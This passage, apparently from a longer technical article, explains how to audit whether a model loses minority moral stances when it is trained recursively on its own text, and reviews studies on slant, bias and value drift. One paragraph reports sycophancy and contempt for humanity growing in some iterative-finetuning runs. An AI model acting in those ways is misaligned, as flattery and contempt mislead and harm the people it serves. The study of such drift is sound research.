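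| Mean cosine distance | 0.406 | 0.404 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| Answers against | 20% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 18% |
| Stance entropy, in bits | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Viewpoints found in the 400 answers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The number of opposing answers falls from 80 to 4, while distinct-2 barely changes. Mean cosine distance falls by 0.006, as the earlier formula predicts if answers on the same side are 0.40 apart and opposing answers are 0.42 apart.

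For a share of 5% in 400 answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 2 percentage points. For a share of 20%, it is about 4 points. The margin for the fall from 20% to 12% is about 5 points, so sampling error in the audit is unlikely to explain the 8-point change. The formula is less reliable for very small shares, such as 4 opposing answers out of 400, for which a better method gives a range from 0.4% to 2.5%.

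These margins don't account for labelling errors, so people should read the four remaining answers. A viewpoint missing from all 400 answers could still have a true share of up to about 0.75%, by the earlier rule of thumb.

The control's share of opposing answers fell by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the loss therefore came with the switch to the model's own text, at least in this one run.

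### Reading the pattern of scores

Other combinations of scores call for other explanations:

| Wording and embedding scores | Stances and viewpoints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Both stay level | The model repeats itself more but still argues the same viewpoints. |
| Stay level or rise | The minority stance shrinks | One side is disappearing behind varied wording. |
| Fall | Both shrink | The model is losing variety of every kind. |
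| Any | Stances stay level, viewpoints disappear | Both sides survive, but with fewer reasons. |
| Any | The majority changes, entropy stays level | The average stance has moved without a loss of spread. |
| Any | "Mixed" or "none" replaces "for" and "against" | The model has become more even-handed, vaguer or more likely to refuse. |

If the control changes in the same way, the cause is probably the extra training rather than the model's own outputs.

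A shift in a model's average stance is especially easy to confuse with a loss of spread. If a model goes from 60% for and 40% against to 40% for and 60% against, its average stance changes but its entropy stays the same. Entropy can also fall to zero while the average stays the same, as when a model that was evenly split between for and against starts giving only mixed answers.

### How much loss to expect from chance

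A minority stance can shrink even if nothing in the training favours the majority. Suppose that each generation learns from n answers to a question, sampled from the previous generation, and reproduces their proportions exactly. Now draw two answers from the new generation. With probability 1/n, both copy the same training answer, so they agree. Otherwise they copy two different training answers, which disagree as often as two answers from the previous generation did. The expected chance of disagreement therefore shrinks by the same factor every time:

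disagreement after m generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵐ × disagreement at the start

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple model of next-word prediction. With n = 20, the factor after five generations is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, a loss of 23%. This is the null case, the loss expected from chance alone.

In the invented audit, two answers from generation 0 disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. With n = 20, chance alone should reduce this probability to about 0.25 by generation 5, but it falls to 0.02.

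That comparison covers one question in one chain of training, so it can't rule out chance. The formula gives an average over many possible chains, and individual chains vary widely. With n = 20, for example, a 20% minority has about a 24% chance of disappearing within five generations.

Chance is easier to rule out when n is large. With 400 training answers per question, the expected loss of disagreement over five generations is only 1.2%, and a fall from 20% to 1% would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Here n is the number of answers each generation trains on, not the number the auditor collects.

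Auditors can also average the minority share across many questions. Chance makes a minority stance grow on some questions and shrink on others, but doesn't change its expected share. Over 50 unrelated questions that all start with a 20% minority and have n = 20, the average share after five generations should be within about 5 points of 20%. If it is 1%, something other than chance is shifting the answers towards the majority.

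The temperature used to write the training answers could have caused the decline. Suppose the stance depends on a single word, such as "yes" or "no", and each generation writes its training answers at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1. This raises the majority's odds to the power 1/0.8 in each generation. A 20% minority would fall to 15% after one generation, 6% after three and 1.4% after five, even with unlimited training answers. The invented audit shows almost the same decline.

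Training partly on human text limits how much disagreement a model loses by chance. According to another formula from Seddik and colleagues, expected disagreement levels off about 7% below its starting value if every generation trains on the same 20 human answers plus 20 from its predecessor.

Real models may depart from the null case in either direction. Seddik and colleagues' theory treats each context separately, as if nothing else a model learned affected its answers about assisted dying. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on answers about suicide or abortion could help preserve a religious argument against assisted dying, which would slow the loss. Shared parameters could also shift the answers to many questions in the same direction at once, in which case 50 questions would provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. If every round starts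 again from the original model, opinions it learned from human text can reappear.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) uses a null case of this kind for rare words, comparing a simple language model with random draws from the word frequencies in its training text. If the model loses rare words faster than the random draws do, the model itself adds to the loss. If it loses them more slowly, something is restoring them. After 12 generations of training only on its own samples, the model had lost four fifths of its rare words. Adding any share of fresh human text stopped the decline. An audit could apply the same comparison to stances.

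### Political slant over generations

As of early December 2026, no study appears to track how the spread of a model's moral stances changes over successive generations. The closest studies track political slant, bias or personality traits, or track stances within a single course of training.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each generation of the model then wrote continuations of those articles, and the next generation trained on those continuations, up to generation 10. A classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.92 labelled the slant of each article.

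The right-leaning share was 46.8% before fine-tuning, 53.7% in generation 0 and 67.6% at its peak in generation 6. The first increase came from training on balanced human text, so a control run that used human text throughout would have been valuable, but none of the six training runs did this.

Wang and colleagues report the share of each slant, not a measure of spread, but their figures suggest the spread narrowed. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, which leaves roughly 11% for left-leaning articles in generation 0 and almost nothing in generation 6. By these estimates, entropy fell from about 1.4 bits to 0.9. This is the closest published result to the loss of one side in the invented audit.

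The GPT-2 experiment is weak evidence about moral stances in current models. GPT-2 is small and very old, and the labels describe the kind of outlet an article resembles, not its position on a stated claim. The models always generated the most probable next word, so a slight preference for one framing could determine the framing of every article. By generation 10, the text was also largely incoherent, which makes the later labels less reliable.

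Wang and colleagues also tested whether human text prevents the shift. When they kept 10% of the real articles in every round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in generation 10 and the text stayed coherent. When they started again with only centrist articles, keeping 10% of them also preserved text quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Adding human text can't preserve a minority view that the text doesn't contain, and a good quality score doesn't show that the view has survived.

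They also argue that slant and quality have separate causes inside the model. Of its 9,216 neurons, changes in 3,243 were correlated with changes in slant and 1,033 with changes in quality, but only 389 with both. However, two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the small overlap is not strong evidence that separate groups of neurons control slant and quality.

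Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, come closer to measuring spread. They trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on tweets by US senators for 20 generations, adding each generation's tweets to the pool of training text. They varied the proportion of left-wing tweets in the human data from 0 to 100%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the political lean of the generated tweets, which the researchers divided into eight groups.

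Extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. The average leaning alone would have been confusing, because it moved towards the centre when the human data was strongly partisan, farther left when the data leaned moderately left, and from right to left of centre when the data leaned moderately right.

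In a separate experiment on the same senators' tweets, embedding distance fell only slightly. The two results resemble the pattern in which opinions narrow while a semantic score stays nearly level. But the results come from different runs, and the researchers report the changes in political lean only in graphs. They also pooled tweets on many subjects, so the results don't show whether the model still argued both sides of any single issue.

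Kovač and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together and tested whether properties of the human text in one domain predicted losses of quality or diversity in the others. Only 3 of the 72 cross-domain relationships were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. If stances behave the same way, a loss of diversity in a model's tweets might not appear in its encyclopedia-style answers, so auditors should include in their tests the kinds of text that the model trained on.

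### Bias and traits

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* measured a gender gap, not the average stance or the spread of stances. The study is most useful as an example of how to design an audit, because it has a control and reports several kinds of score for every round.

It also shows why the scores should be reported together. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gender gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8 points in two rounds, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. Over the five rounds, the MMLU score dropped from 42.1% to 24.6%, close to random guessing on a test with four options, and the model became worse at recognising professions. The gap may therefore have narrowed because the weaker model made more mistakes about everyone, not because it recovered.

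*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tracked the average strength of seven traits, including sycophancy and contempt for humanity. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 100, and a trait counted as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth generation or later. When each generation started from the original model and was trained to imitate its predecessor's text, traits mostly stayed level or faded. In the free-form document experiments, they grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

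Larger training samples usually kept the traits steadier. One persona survived at least 20 generations when the samples were large enough, but it did not grow stronger. This is consistent with small samples losing information by chance, although a trait score doesn't measure whether rare opinions survived.

Traits often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation continued from the previous one and was trained to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The text remained fairly coherent. Restarting each generation from the original model mostly prevented this growth. As a trait grew, the model's word choice at first became less predictable, so a diversity score based on unpredictability would have risen while the model was adopting a single persona.

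*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains models on moral arguments, using rewards that the models assign to themselves. Its tests check whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered and whether the model sides with whoever tells the story. They measure how stable the verdicts are, not how many different positions the model takes.

### Stances during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements of stance, following models through post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They selected 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At many points during training, they collected five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o labelled the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched human judgment in 92 of 100 sampled cases.

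Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the training text. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral share by 38 percentage points, peaking within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supporting share by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, so this experiment resembles one round of training on another model's outputs. It suggests that a model can pick up the stances in such text even when the text is meant only to teach it to follow instructions.

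Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on standard datasets does little to change a model's stances, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar ones. Some of their figures show larger changes than this suggests. On climate change, one tuning method raised the share of supporting answers by 27 points and another by 20. When the researchers instead built pairs of answers that took opposite sides and rewarded the supporting one, a third method raised support on immigration by 53 points.

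The study measures how much each stance's share changes and how long the change takes. It could also calculate entropy from these shares, but only for a whole topic, because it averages the answers over all 50 questions on that topic. Five answers per question are too few to check each question separately, since a stance with a 20% share would be missing from about a third of such samples.
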